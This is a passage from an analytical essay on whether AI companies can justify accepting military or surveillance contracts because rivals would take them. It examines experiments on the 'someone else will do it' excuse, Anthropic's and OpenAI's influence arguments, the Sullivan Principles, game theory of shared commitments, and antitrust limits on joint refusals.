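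Green proposes five conditions for a justification, including whether refusing would unavoidably harm the person deciding, whether taking part would encourage others to behave badly, and whether refusing would seriously harm other people. His example of unavoidable harm is a manager whose every alternative would put the firm out of business. A start-up with one customer might qualify. Losing the fee alone would not have qualified Google in 2026, although a designation like Anthropic's could bring even a large firm closer.

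He criticises Glover for counting the effects of an act while ignoring the public rule it implies. If AI firms publicly accepted the rule that a supplier may drop a limit once one competitor has dropped it, a customer would need only one permissive supplier to remove the limit from every contract. Green similarly argues that giving in to a threat like the one Williams's traveller faces invites others to use people as agents of violence. In the same way, a supplier that abandons its limits under an ultimatum shows the customer that ultimatums work.

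The condition about harm to others covers people who take part because their replacement would be worse. Jewish leaders on councils in German-occupied areas often used this reasoning to defend cooperating with the Nazis. Green accepts the logic but notes that their prediction usually turned out to be tragically wrong. AI executives face nothing comparable, but they too may sincerely but wrongly predict that a rival would do more harm.

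In the reply *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, De George (1991) recalls that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if it contained ten just men. Abraham didn't argue that people there were just because they did what everyone else did.

### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when someone else could do the harm instead. In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a mouse die. Of those who decided alone, about 46% let the mouse die for €10. Others traded in a market, where a mouse died if a buyer and a seller agreed on a price. When one buyer faced one seller, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. With seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% were.

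The researchers thought the belief that someone else will buy or sell if you don't might be part of the explanation, according to a press release that TherapyToronto reposted. But most of the increase appeared in the market with one buyer and one seller, where nobody could replace a seller who refused. Adding competitors raised the figure by only about four percentage points.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result but disputed its cause. People in the markets had decided repeatedly, while those deciding alone had decided once, and additional treatments showed that this repetition caused the difference, not the market. A firm that gets the same request every year might likewise become more willing to accept it, even without a rival.

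A later experiment in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) more directly tested the effect of knowing that someone else might do it. People in groups of eight decided at the same time whether to take money, and if even one person took it, eight mice died. Significantly more people agreed to the killing than in a baseline where each person decided whether one mouse would die.

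A simple calculation shows why this matters for an industry with several suppliers. Suppose 46% of people accept, as in the 2013 experiment, whether they decide alone or in a group. Eight people deciding separately would kill 3.7 mice on average. If they decide as a group and one acceptance kills all eight mice, at least one person accepts 99.3% of the time, so 7.9 mice die on average. Deaths more than double even if nobody becomes less moral, because the least scrupulous person decides for the whole group.

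By the same arithmetic, not everyone who accepted in the group was necessarily making excuses. The chance that all seven others refuse is 1.3%, so accepting adds about 0.1 mouse deaths on average, compared with one death for a person who decides alone. Someone who cares only about consequences therefore has good reason to be more willing to take the money in the group. The experiment shows that people respond to having less effect on the outcome, but it doesn't show whether that response is self-deception.

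Bartling and Özdemir ran a series of experiments on the "someone else will do it" excuse, published as *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023). In the 2017 working paper of the same title, they reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish action. When no norm existed, people were more likely to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise do so. In the published version, they describe the data more cautiously, as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

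The mouse experiments may fit this pattern. Nearly half the people who decided alone took the money, so there was no strong shared norm against it, and the excuse should have the most effect when such a norm is missing. The two sets of experiments used different tasks, so this is only a possible way to reconcile their results. None of the experiments involved a company, where managers can spread responsibility among themselves but also have to explain their choice to staff and the press.

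### When the argument is strong

The argument is strongest when many equal suppliers are available and no norm condemns the work. Facial recognition for American police in 2020 came close to meeting both conditions. Specialists already dominated the market, and people disagreed about whether police should use the technology at all. If IBM had argued that its withdrawal would barely change how much surveillance took place, it would probably have been right. It could still have refused for other reasons, such as for its employees' sake or to influence legislation.

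The argument is harder to judge for lethal military AI. Most of the commercial AI firms in Bowne's survey were comfortable with such work, so there is no general norm against it. But only a few companies can supply the most capable models, so a refusal by one of them can delay a project or lower its quality, even if another supplier is willing.

The argument is weakest when there are few suppliers and they share a norm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for example, all say they oppose using their models for mass surveillance of Americans. If one of them says that another would do the work anyway, it is predicting that a competitor will break its stated principles. The prediction could be right, and xAI had already accepted all lawful uses in early 2026. But a firm that makes this prediction should be able to say which rival it means, how soon that rival could take over, and whether the rival's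 model would do the job as well.

Even if someone else would do the work just as well, that doesn't justify accepting every project. Torturers are easy to replace, but most people would still condemn someone who took the job for the salary. The comparison is extreme, but it shows that a strong enough norm against the work can outweigh a correct prediction that someone else will do it.

A firm that accepts a project only because a rival would otherwise do it should be willing to refuse once its rivals refuse. If it would still want the contract then, it did not accept because of its rivals.

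## Does taking part give a firm influence over the technology?

Taking part has given AI firms some influence over their rivals and, for a time, over what a customer could do with their models. Their influence over the customer has tended to shrink once that customer found other suppliers. The replacement argument says only that refusing makes no difference. The influence argument goes further and claims that accepting does some good:

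1. Someone will build the technology whether or not our firm takes part.
2. The firms that build it shape how people use it.
3. A careful firm will shape it better than the firm that would take its place.
4. So a careful firm should take part, even if that sometimes means accepting work it dislikes.

The first step is the replacement argument again. The third, that the rival would do more harm, has some support, because AI firms differ. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. Anthropic received the highest mark, a C+, and xAI received an F. The experts also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". The second step needs the most evidence, since a firm can build a technology and still have little say over it.

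### Who makes the argument

Anthropic has made the argument in two forms, the earlier of which is about research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that many of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. People who want to study these problems therefore need access to such models. This is a reason to train powerful models, but it gives no guidance on whom to sell them to. It bears on doubtful projects because training is expensive, and the money has to come from customers or investors.

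Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its model to have, describes building a potentially dangerous technology as "a calculated bet". Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground" to less careful developers.

OpenAI reasons similarly about military work. Explaining its Pentagon agreement, it wrote that a good future would require "real and deep collaboration between the government and the AI labs". On the morning of the day OpenAI announced the deal, Altman told CNBC that companies should work with the military if it respects legal protections and "the few red lines" they share, as Bond and Brumfiel reported in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

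The argument can also lead a firm to accept money it would rather not take. In July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a leaked Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. A year earlier it had turned down Saudi money on national security grounds. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Amodei estimated the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and wrote that "without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as conceding that the plan would "enrich dictators". He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

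Amodei blamed a race to the bottom in which AI companies gained an advantage by moving closer to Gulf governments, and said that Anthropic was now "stuck with it as an individual company". This is one of the few documents in which an AI executive says plainly that rivals led his firm to accept something he disliked. He was writing to his own staff, which makes his account more credible than a press statement, though he also needed to persuade them.

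Amodei was willing to accept Gulf investment, but he still thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware and ruled out building data centres in the Gulf, according to Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of "Ethical AI" Startup Anthropic*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was one of the firms that co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX also joined the $65 billion round that followed. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI too, so Amodei was right that rivals would take the money. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic would have fallen behind without MGX's money, because they don't know how much MGX invested in these rounds.

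### Contracts, safeguards, advice and information

Contract terms are the most direct way to influence a customer. A supplier can win limits on how its technology is used, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon used Claude for about two years under its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Jerry McGinn, who studies the defence industry at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Bond and Brumfiel that Pentagon contractors don't usually get to say how the military uses their products, because otherwise the two sides would be "negotiating use cases for every contract".

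It can also be hard to tell what influence a supplier has gained. A week before the war with Iran, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" military uses of its models. That is hard to reconcile with Claude's role in the strikes on the war's first day. Either the report was wrong or the wider ban no longer had much effect.

Technical safeguards let a supplier enforce a limit without relying on the customer. Microsoft, for example, could cut off Unit 8200 because the unit was using Microsoft's servers. But a supplier can sign away this power, as Google did when it agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request.

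Advice influences a government only if officials want to listen, and OpenAI's first attempt failed. It had asked officials to try to settle the government's dispute with Anthropic, and had told them that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Three days after OpenAI published this, Hegseth formally made the designation. He had already announced it publicly, so OpenAI was asking him for an embarrassing reversal. The Pentagon's promised working group might have more influence on questions that officials haven't yet decided.

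Anthropic apparently knew no more than outsiders about how a customer used its technology, even though it was the supplier. On 28 February 2026 a missile killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Manson and Chang's *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei in June whether Claude had played a part, he replied that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He still thought the military had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he couldn't know that either.

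Asking how a technology was used can also irritate a customer. After the January raid in Venezuela, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir executive how the military had used Claude. Word apparently reached the Pentagon and annoyed Hegseth, according to Nonzero's *Dario Amodei isn't the hero we need*, a commentary that criticises Amodei for not objecting to the raid.

### Did other labs follow Anthropic's safety policy?

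The clearest evidence is of influence over rivals rather than customers. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which named dangerous abilities that future models might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions Anthropic would need in place before it built or released such a model. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which firms copy each other's precautions.

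Other developers published similar policies. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed Anthropic, and *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* finds that the three leading frameworks have a similar basic structure. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these policies in their rules for frontier developers.

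Anthropic can't take all the credit for frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR therefore helped to steer developers without building frontier models itself, which counts against the claim that outsiders have no influence, though it did need a developer to adopt the idea first. Governments also pushed companies to adopt these policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and four more joined later. METR's comparison covered three policies in August 2024 and twelve by December 2025, so most companies published theirs after making or seeing that promise.

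The companies copied the form of the policies more than their substance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks, and the median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of its peers would score 54%. Many commitments were too vague to tell whether the company had kept them.

If the policies spread because other firms copied Anthropic, those firms might also have weakened theirs when Anthropic did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, and Williams and Freund worried that others would use this as an excuse. By July the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pause pledges too.

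But the timing doesn't show that Anthropic's rivals were following its decision. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, contained a similar escape clause. Rivals may have copied Anthropic's idea of making a promise depend on what competitors do, but they had the same commercial reasons for wanting such a clause.

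The frameworks also have little bearing on which customers a firm accepts. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, and none of the nine common elements METR lists is about refusing a customer. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

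### Why a threat to leave matters

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of influence from the inside. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice time to work, but voice is much more effective when everyone involved knows they could leave.

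The same reasoning applies to a supplier that wants a limit in a contract. Suppose the limit would cost the customer *C*, losing the supplier would cost it *L*, and the customer thinks there is a probability *q* that the supplier will leave if it doesn't get the limit. The customer should agree if

*C* < *q* × *L*.

If the limit costs the customer 3, for example, the outcome depends on the supplier's position:

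| Supplier | Cost of losing it (*L*) | Chance it leaves (*q*) | Expected loss | Does the customer agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace, could afford to leave | 10 | 50% | 5 | Yes |
| Easy to replace, could afford to leave | 4 | 50% | 2 | No |
| Hard to replace, depends on this customer | 10 | 10% | 1 | No |

When a firm earns most of its money from one customer, the customer knows the firm can't afford to leave, so the firm's objections carry little weight even if its product is excellent.

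In February 2026 Anthropic was hard to replace and could afford to leave, but the Pentagon still refused its terms, probably because a concession to one supplier would have undermined Hegseth's order to put the same term in every AI contract. That made *C* much larger than the two exceptions alone would have made it.

This reasoning also creates a problem for firms that use the replacement and influence arguments together. If a rival would do the job just as well, *L* is small and the firm has little power to demand anything from the customer, though it could still have influence in other ways, such as by setting an example to other suppliers. If a firm believes that staying always does more good than leaving, *q* is zero, and a customer that realises this has no reason to make concessions.

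A customer can also lower *q* by punishing suppliers that leave. Duffy points out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the only remedy OpenAI named if the government breaks their contract is to terminate it. Anthropic had also assumed it was free to leave, until Hegseth punished it.

In the Gulf memo, Amodei recognised that an investor could have this kind of power over Anthropic. He wanted the investment to be purely financial, but wrote that an implicit promise of money in later rounds could give investors "some soft power" and make it harder for Anthropic to resist their other requests. The investor can threaten to leave, and the AI firm needs it to stay. There is no public evidence that MGX has used such power, though its use would be difficult to detect.

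### The Sullivan Principles

The best-studied test of the influence argument outside AI took place in South Africa under apartheid. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971 as its first Black director and urged the company to leave the country. Shareholders overwhelmingly rejected the idea. In 1977 he instead launched a code of conduct for American companies that stayed, with six principles:

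- no segregation in eating, comfort and work facilities
- equal and fair employment practices
- equal pay for equal or comparable work
- training to prepare Black workers for supervisory, office and technical jobs
- more Black managers and supervisors
- better housing, transport, schooling and health care for workers outside their jobs.

Twelve companies signed at first, and well over 100 did eventually. The consultancy Arthur D. Little graded them every year, mainly from their own reports. In the 1980s Sullivan also asked the companies to work against the apartheid laws themselves.

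S. Prakash Sethi and Oliver Williams, who wrote a history of the code, credit the companies with improving working conditions, training and education. Progress in promoting Black workers to management was slower. In *Decoding Corporate Camouflage* (1980), Elizabeth Schmidt argued that the code reached only a tiny share of Black workers and didn't address the support that American oil, vehicles and computers gave the state, while giving companies a respectable reason to stay.

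Nobody can say exactly how much the code achieved. South Africa gave Black trade unions legal recognition in 1979, and employers were short of skilled workers, so some of the improvements would probably have happened without it. Pressure from outside the companies also gave managers a reason to take the code's grades seriously, because some American universities and pension funds sold their shares in companies that hadn't signed or had received poor grades.

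In 1985 Sullivan said he would call on American companies to leave South Africa if it didn't end apartheid within two years. When the deadline passed in May 1987, Black South Africans still couldn't vote in national elections. The next month he called for the companies to withdraw and for the United States to stop trading with South Africa. He thought the code had improved people's working lives but had failed to end apartheid.

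Leaving South Africa didn't clearly work better than staying. General Motors and IBM announced their departures in October 1986, but the local businesses that took over kept selling their products. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found in 1999 that the boycott had little visible effect on the share prices of companies with South African operations. Apartheid ended in the early 1990s, and scholars still disagree about how much foreign economic pressure contributed.

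The companies in South Africa had the most influence over things they controlled themselves, such as their canteens, wages and training, and much less over the government. An AI firm likewise controls its own models and staff, but a firm that supplies a military or an intelligence agency usually hopes to influence government decisions. In that respect it is closer to the companies that sold computers to the South African state than to one that desegregated a factory.

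### Objections

One objection is that the influence argument can justify anything, because a firm can defend each compromise as keeping it in a position to do good later, and the good may never come. Hirschman noticed that as an organisation deteriorates, the people who stay can become more convinced that they must remain to prevent the worst.

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is a reassuring example. The company is the best-known proponent of the argument for taking part, and it stopped at a point it had named beforehand, although doing so put billions of dollars at risk. The Gulf investment is less reassuring, because Anthropic's objection to investment from the region lasted only about a year once it needed more money.

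A careful firm that joins a race also adds a competitor, which raises the risk in most of the race models described earlier. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it had to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap with the best public models had narrowed.

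That policy reduces the harm of joining a race, but it can't help a firm that is already in front. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, some for under $50 per run, according to the Future of Life Institute. A defender could say that someone else would soon have built such a model, and that it was better for a firm willing to restrict access to build one first. The strength of this reply depends on how much sooner the model arrived because Anthropic was competing, which nobody can observe.

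Insiders may also come to share the customer's aims. James Thomson, who worked in the Johnson administration, described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War were treated as licensed dissenters, whose colleagues expected their objections, listened politely and carried on. Hirschman used Thomson's account to explain why staying can make dissent harmless. The ethics staff who rarely managed to stop a product launch may have had a similar experience.

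When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether he was comfortable with Claude helping the military hit more targets, he said he supported making the military more effective because strength deters wars. But he had argued in 2024, before Anthropic's Pentagon contract, that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, so the interview is weak evidence that the Pentagon changed his mind. The four companies that abandoned their bans on military use could have been persuaded by better arguments, money or a new political climate. These explanations are hard to distinguish without a record of what each firm believed before it signed a contract.

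### How a firm could test the claim

A firm can make its claim to influence testable by stating its limits before negotiating, in terms specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. For example, "no bulk purchase of Americans' location records" is easier to check than "no mass surveillance".

The firm would also need a public record of the terms it won, including what the customer first asked for. The Pentagon's contracts allow an unusually good comparison, because it has bought similar models from several companies within months. If a careful firm's contract has the same terms as a permissive rival's, taking part hasn't improved the terms. Outsiders can't yet make this comparison properly, because the full contracts aren't public. Military secrecy is an obstacle, but a firm could publish the limits on its model without describing any operation. The record should also state whether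 the firm can detect a breach, which Anthropic couldn't do, according to Amodei's account of the Minab strike.

Finally, the firm should say in advance what would make it leave. Sullivan set a date and a condition, and acted when the date passed. Anthropic's original scaling policy gave conditions for pausing, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, although it was easy to get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A firm's commitment to leave would be more credible if someone other than its managers decided when the conditions had been met.

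If a firm announces the point at which it would leave a project, the customer may treat this as a threat and retaliate. The firm also needs enough other income to survive leaving. A firm without that income may still have good reasons to take a doubtful project, such as protecting its employees' jobs, but it shouldn't expect much influence over the customer.

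## What would make a shared commitment hold?

A shared commitment is a joint promise by several firms in a sector, such as to refuse the same kind of contract. It holds if each firm expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. That requires either a penalty or the prospect of losing enough future business, and a capable rival that stays outside the commitment can undo both. Competition law also limits what rivals may promise each other. A law that binds the customer is therefore often a better way to enforce a red line, meaning a use that a firm won't allow whatever the customer offers.

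### What it takes to keep two firms refusing

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-firm example, each firm gets 0 if both refuse the contract and −2 if both accept. If only one accepts, it gets 3 and the other gets −3.

Suppose the two firms agree to refuse, and a firm that accepts anyway pays a fine. If its rival keeps the agreement, a firm gets 3 minus the fine by accepting and 0 by refusing, so a fine above 3 makes refusing the better choice. The same fine also works if the rival cheats, because accepting then brings less than −5 and refusing brings −3.

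Deterrence depends on the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If only one breach in four is detected, the fine has to be above 12, which is more than the whole contract is worth.

A fine that is too small can give each firm a reason to do the opposite of its rival. With an expected fine of 2, a firm whose rival refuses the project gets 1 by accepting, so it accepts. If its rival accepts, it gets −4 by accepting and −3 by refusing, so it refuses. The likely result is that one firm keeps the commitment and the other breaks it. Askell and colleagues point out that in games of this kind, the more a firm trusts its rival to cooperate, the less willing it is to cooperate itself.

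Future contracts can replace the fine. Suppose a similar contract comes up every year, and each firm refuses until the other accepts once, after which both always accept. Let δ be the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's, allowing for impatience and for the chance that there won't be another contract. Keeping the promise brings 0 every year. Breaking it brings 3 now and −2 in every later year:

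3 − 2δ − 2δ² − … = 3 − 2δ/(1 − δ)

This is 0 or less when 2δ ≥ 3(1 − δ), which means δ must be at least 0.6, the threshold given earlier.

Secrecy makes a shared commitment harder to sustain. If the cheater collects 3 a year for *k* years before its rival finds out, the condition becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ 0.6. δ must then be at least about 0.77 if the cheating stays hidden for two years, and about 0.88 if it stays hidden for four.

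Ending cooperation forever is also a drastic response to a possible misunderstanding. If there is a 10% chance each year that one firm wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the agreement lasts ten years on average, so Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness. In the example, one year of retaliation never deters a breach, because the cheater gains 3 from the breach and loses at most 2 from the retaliation. Two years are enough if δ is at least 0.82.

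A worse problem with retaliation is that a firm retaliates by accepting the doubtful project itself, so enforcing the commitment harms the people under surveillance. A fine or the loss of other customers doesn't have this drawback.

If the rival never signs and always accepts, the signer gets −3 a year by refusing and −2 by accepting, so it does better to accept, however much it values the future. A fine above 1 would make refusing the better choice, but a firm that foresaw this wouldn't sign.

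An agreement can still hold, though, if an outsider would do the work badly. Suppose the outsider, working alone, would do only *h* of the project's 3 units of harm. Refusing then leaves the signer with −*h* and accepting still leaves it with −2, so it keeps refusing as long as *h* is below 2. The agreement therefore needs to include only the firms that could do most of the damage.

### Five conditions

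These results suggest five conditions for a shared commitment to hold. Askell and colleagues use a general version of the same game to reach a similar list of five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

| Condition | Effect in the two-firm example | Closest factor in Askell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the firms that could do most of the harm all sign | A signer is less likely to end up with −3 | Low exposure |
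| Clear red lines | Both firms can recognise a breach | None, though they warn about unclear agreements |
| Checking | Raises the expected fine and shortens the secret gains | Low advantage, high trust |
| Consequences | Reduce the 3 that a lone acceptor gets | Low advantage |
| Trust | Each firm thinks it likelier that the other will refuse | High trust |

The table has no row for shared upside or shared downside because they describe how much better off the firms are when both refuse than when both accept. A commitment can't create that difference, so firms that simply want the contract won't sign, or will sign something that doesn't bind them.

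Trust is enough to sustain cooperation in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires consequences for breaking the commitment. Askell and colleagues note that most observers consider the US nuclear power industry's inspection body more successful than the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions.

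Checking whether rivals are keeping a commitment is difficult because firms have legitimate secrets. Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals share information gradually, so that no firm risks much at any one step. That could work for safety tests, which firms can describe without giving away their models. It is harder for classified contracts, because the customer decides what the supplier may reveal.

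Their paper argues from a simple game and has no data on whether such strategies have worked. It also treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, though they acknowledge that it comes in degrees. Those degrees matter in contracts, where a supplier can keep a red line in name but weaken it with one adjective.

### The staff letter

"We Will Not Be Divided", the open letter that Google and OpenAI employees signed in February 2026, was mostly an attempt to build trust. The employees asked the two companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. They also asked them to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, which implies that they believed both companies were already refusing.

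The letter did little to meet the other conditions. Its red lines were mass domestic surveillance and killing without human oversight, but it didn't define either. More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. According to The Decoder, they wanted a much stricter limit: no surveillance of American citizens at all. Neither letter covered xAI, which had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. According to press reports, the open letter included no threat of consequences if the leaders gave in.

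When OpenAI signed with the Pentagon and said it had kept its red lines, nobody could prove otherwise, because the companies had never agreed on what counted as crossing them.

The employees could have imposed a penalty themselves. If several hundred engineers had promised to resign if their employer accepted, and the employer had believed them, the penalty for accepting might have exceeded the threshold of 3. The first person to make such a promise takes a risk, so the engineers would face an assurance game of their own.

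### Promises that depend on rivals

A firm can also act without an agreement, by making either a unilateral commitment, which binds it whatever its rivals do, or a conditional one, which binds it only if named rivals, or enough of them, do the same. In 2018, OpenAI made an early conditional promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with the right values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

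The most detailed recent example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It deals mainly with catastrophic risks from the company's models rather than with customers, but the officer in charge of the policy reviews major contracts for consistency with it.

In the version of its safety policy published in May 2025, Anthropic promised to pause training of equally capable or stronger models if a model needed better security than the company had in place. If it couldn't control the risk in the meantime, it would withdraw the model from users or delete it. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. Its reason, that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, is the replacement argument. Anthropic also promised that if it ever used the clause, it would admit how high the overall risk was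 and press the US government to regulate.

The new version took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. An appendix makes three conditional promises instead:

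- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

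Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened Anthropic's case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic also said it might later need some safeguards that no single company could put in place, and cited a study by the research organisation RAND as calling the highest level of security "currently not possible". Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

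So Anthropic loosened one promise because of its rivals in the same week that it kept another despite competitive pressure. The difference makes some sense. Claude was hard for the Pentagon to replace at the time, so Anthropic could at least delay the uses it objected to by refusing alone. Pausing training alone would not have affected its competitors' work.

The two-firm example shows a weakness in the new promises. Williams and Freund observe that the old policy started with strict safeguards and allowed Anthropic to relax them if rivals were lax, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and tightens them if rivals are strict. Two firms following the old rule would start by cooperating and continue to do so. If both followed the new one, each would wait for evidence that the other had moved, so neither would move, and in the example they would be stuck at −2 when they could have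 had 0. The second promise also depends on *all* close competitors, so one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from it.

Anthropic's lead clause could break the deadlock if one firm got far enough ahead. The company has since said, in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that statement is not binding.

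Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, though he appreciates its honesty. Both reactions seem fair. A false promise is also bad for rivals, who may rely on it. But a firm that has withdrawn one promise will find it harder to persuade others to trust the next.

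Firms might avoid the waiting problem by copying a feature of many treaties, which take effect only once enough countries have ratified them. Suppose each firm in the example signs a promise to refuse that takes effect only when the other has signed, with an expected fine above 3 for breaking it after that. A firm that signs gets 0 if its rival signs too. If its rival doesn't, the promise never takes effect, both accept and each gets −2, as if neither had signed. Signing can't make a firm worse off, so neither takes a risk by signing first. The scheme still needs somebody to collect the fine, and a firm that simply wants the contract won't sign.

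### Why rivals can't simply agree to refuse

An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer can be illegal. American law normally lets each company choose its own customers. But the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which may include a joint refusal to deal, also called a group boycott.

Two Supreme Court cases show how antitrust law could threaten a shared commitment. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held that this was illegal however good the cause. AI firms insisting on red lines would not be asking for more money, which helps their case. But in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers,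 supposedly to protect patients. Competitors can therefore break the law by agreeing on what to withhold from a customer as well as on what to charge.

The third case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), may be the most awkward. The society's professional code banned competitive bidding because low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and the main argument for a shared commitment among AI firms is close to that one.

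Firms that jointly refused a contract could cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), which protected a boycott of white-owned shops by Black residents of a Mississippi county who were demanding equal treatment. But those residents were customers with a political aim, whereas AI developers compete with each other for the contract they would be refusing.

Conditional commitments carry some of the same antitrust risk. Each firm can announce its own policy and watch what its rivals announce. But in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Court inferred an agreement among film distributors when each went along with a proposal knowing the others had received it too. If a firm publicly said "we will refuse this contract if Google and OpenAI do," a court could see the statement as an offer and the rivals' refusals as acceptance.

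Agreeing on safety standards carries much less antitrust risk for developers than agreeing on which customers to serve. They can probably agree, for example, on how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its effect on competition, provided the process for setting it is fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let a plastic pipe maker hold steel producers liable for packing a meeting to keep plastic pipe out of an electrical safety code. Congress has also limited the antitrust damages for research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government.

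In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined forms of cooperation that researchers had proposed for AI companies, mainly under European competition law. They found some tensions, none acute at the time, and concluded that companies may need to structure some kinds of cooperation carefully. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors generally exempt agreements whose only purpose is to comply with precise requirements in a binding treaty, and they count human rights as part of sustainability. A pact not to take part in surveillance that breaches a treaty might therefore be exempt, if the treaty were precise enough.

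American policy has moved the other way. Askell and colleagues advised firms to keep joint research within official guidelines from 2000, but the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew them in December 2024. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission let the advertising group Omnicom buy a rival on condition that it wouldn't coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. That suggests American regulators are suspicious of joint refusals based on values. An existing exemption in the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors for national defence, but using it for military red lines would require the government to sponsor limits on itself.

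A shared commitment holds best when it includes all the capable suppliers, lets them monitor each other and punishes anyone who breaks it. Competition authorities look for the same features in a cartel, so a loose, voluntary standard is legally safer, but it is also easier to ignore.

### Writing the red lines into law

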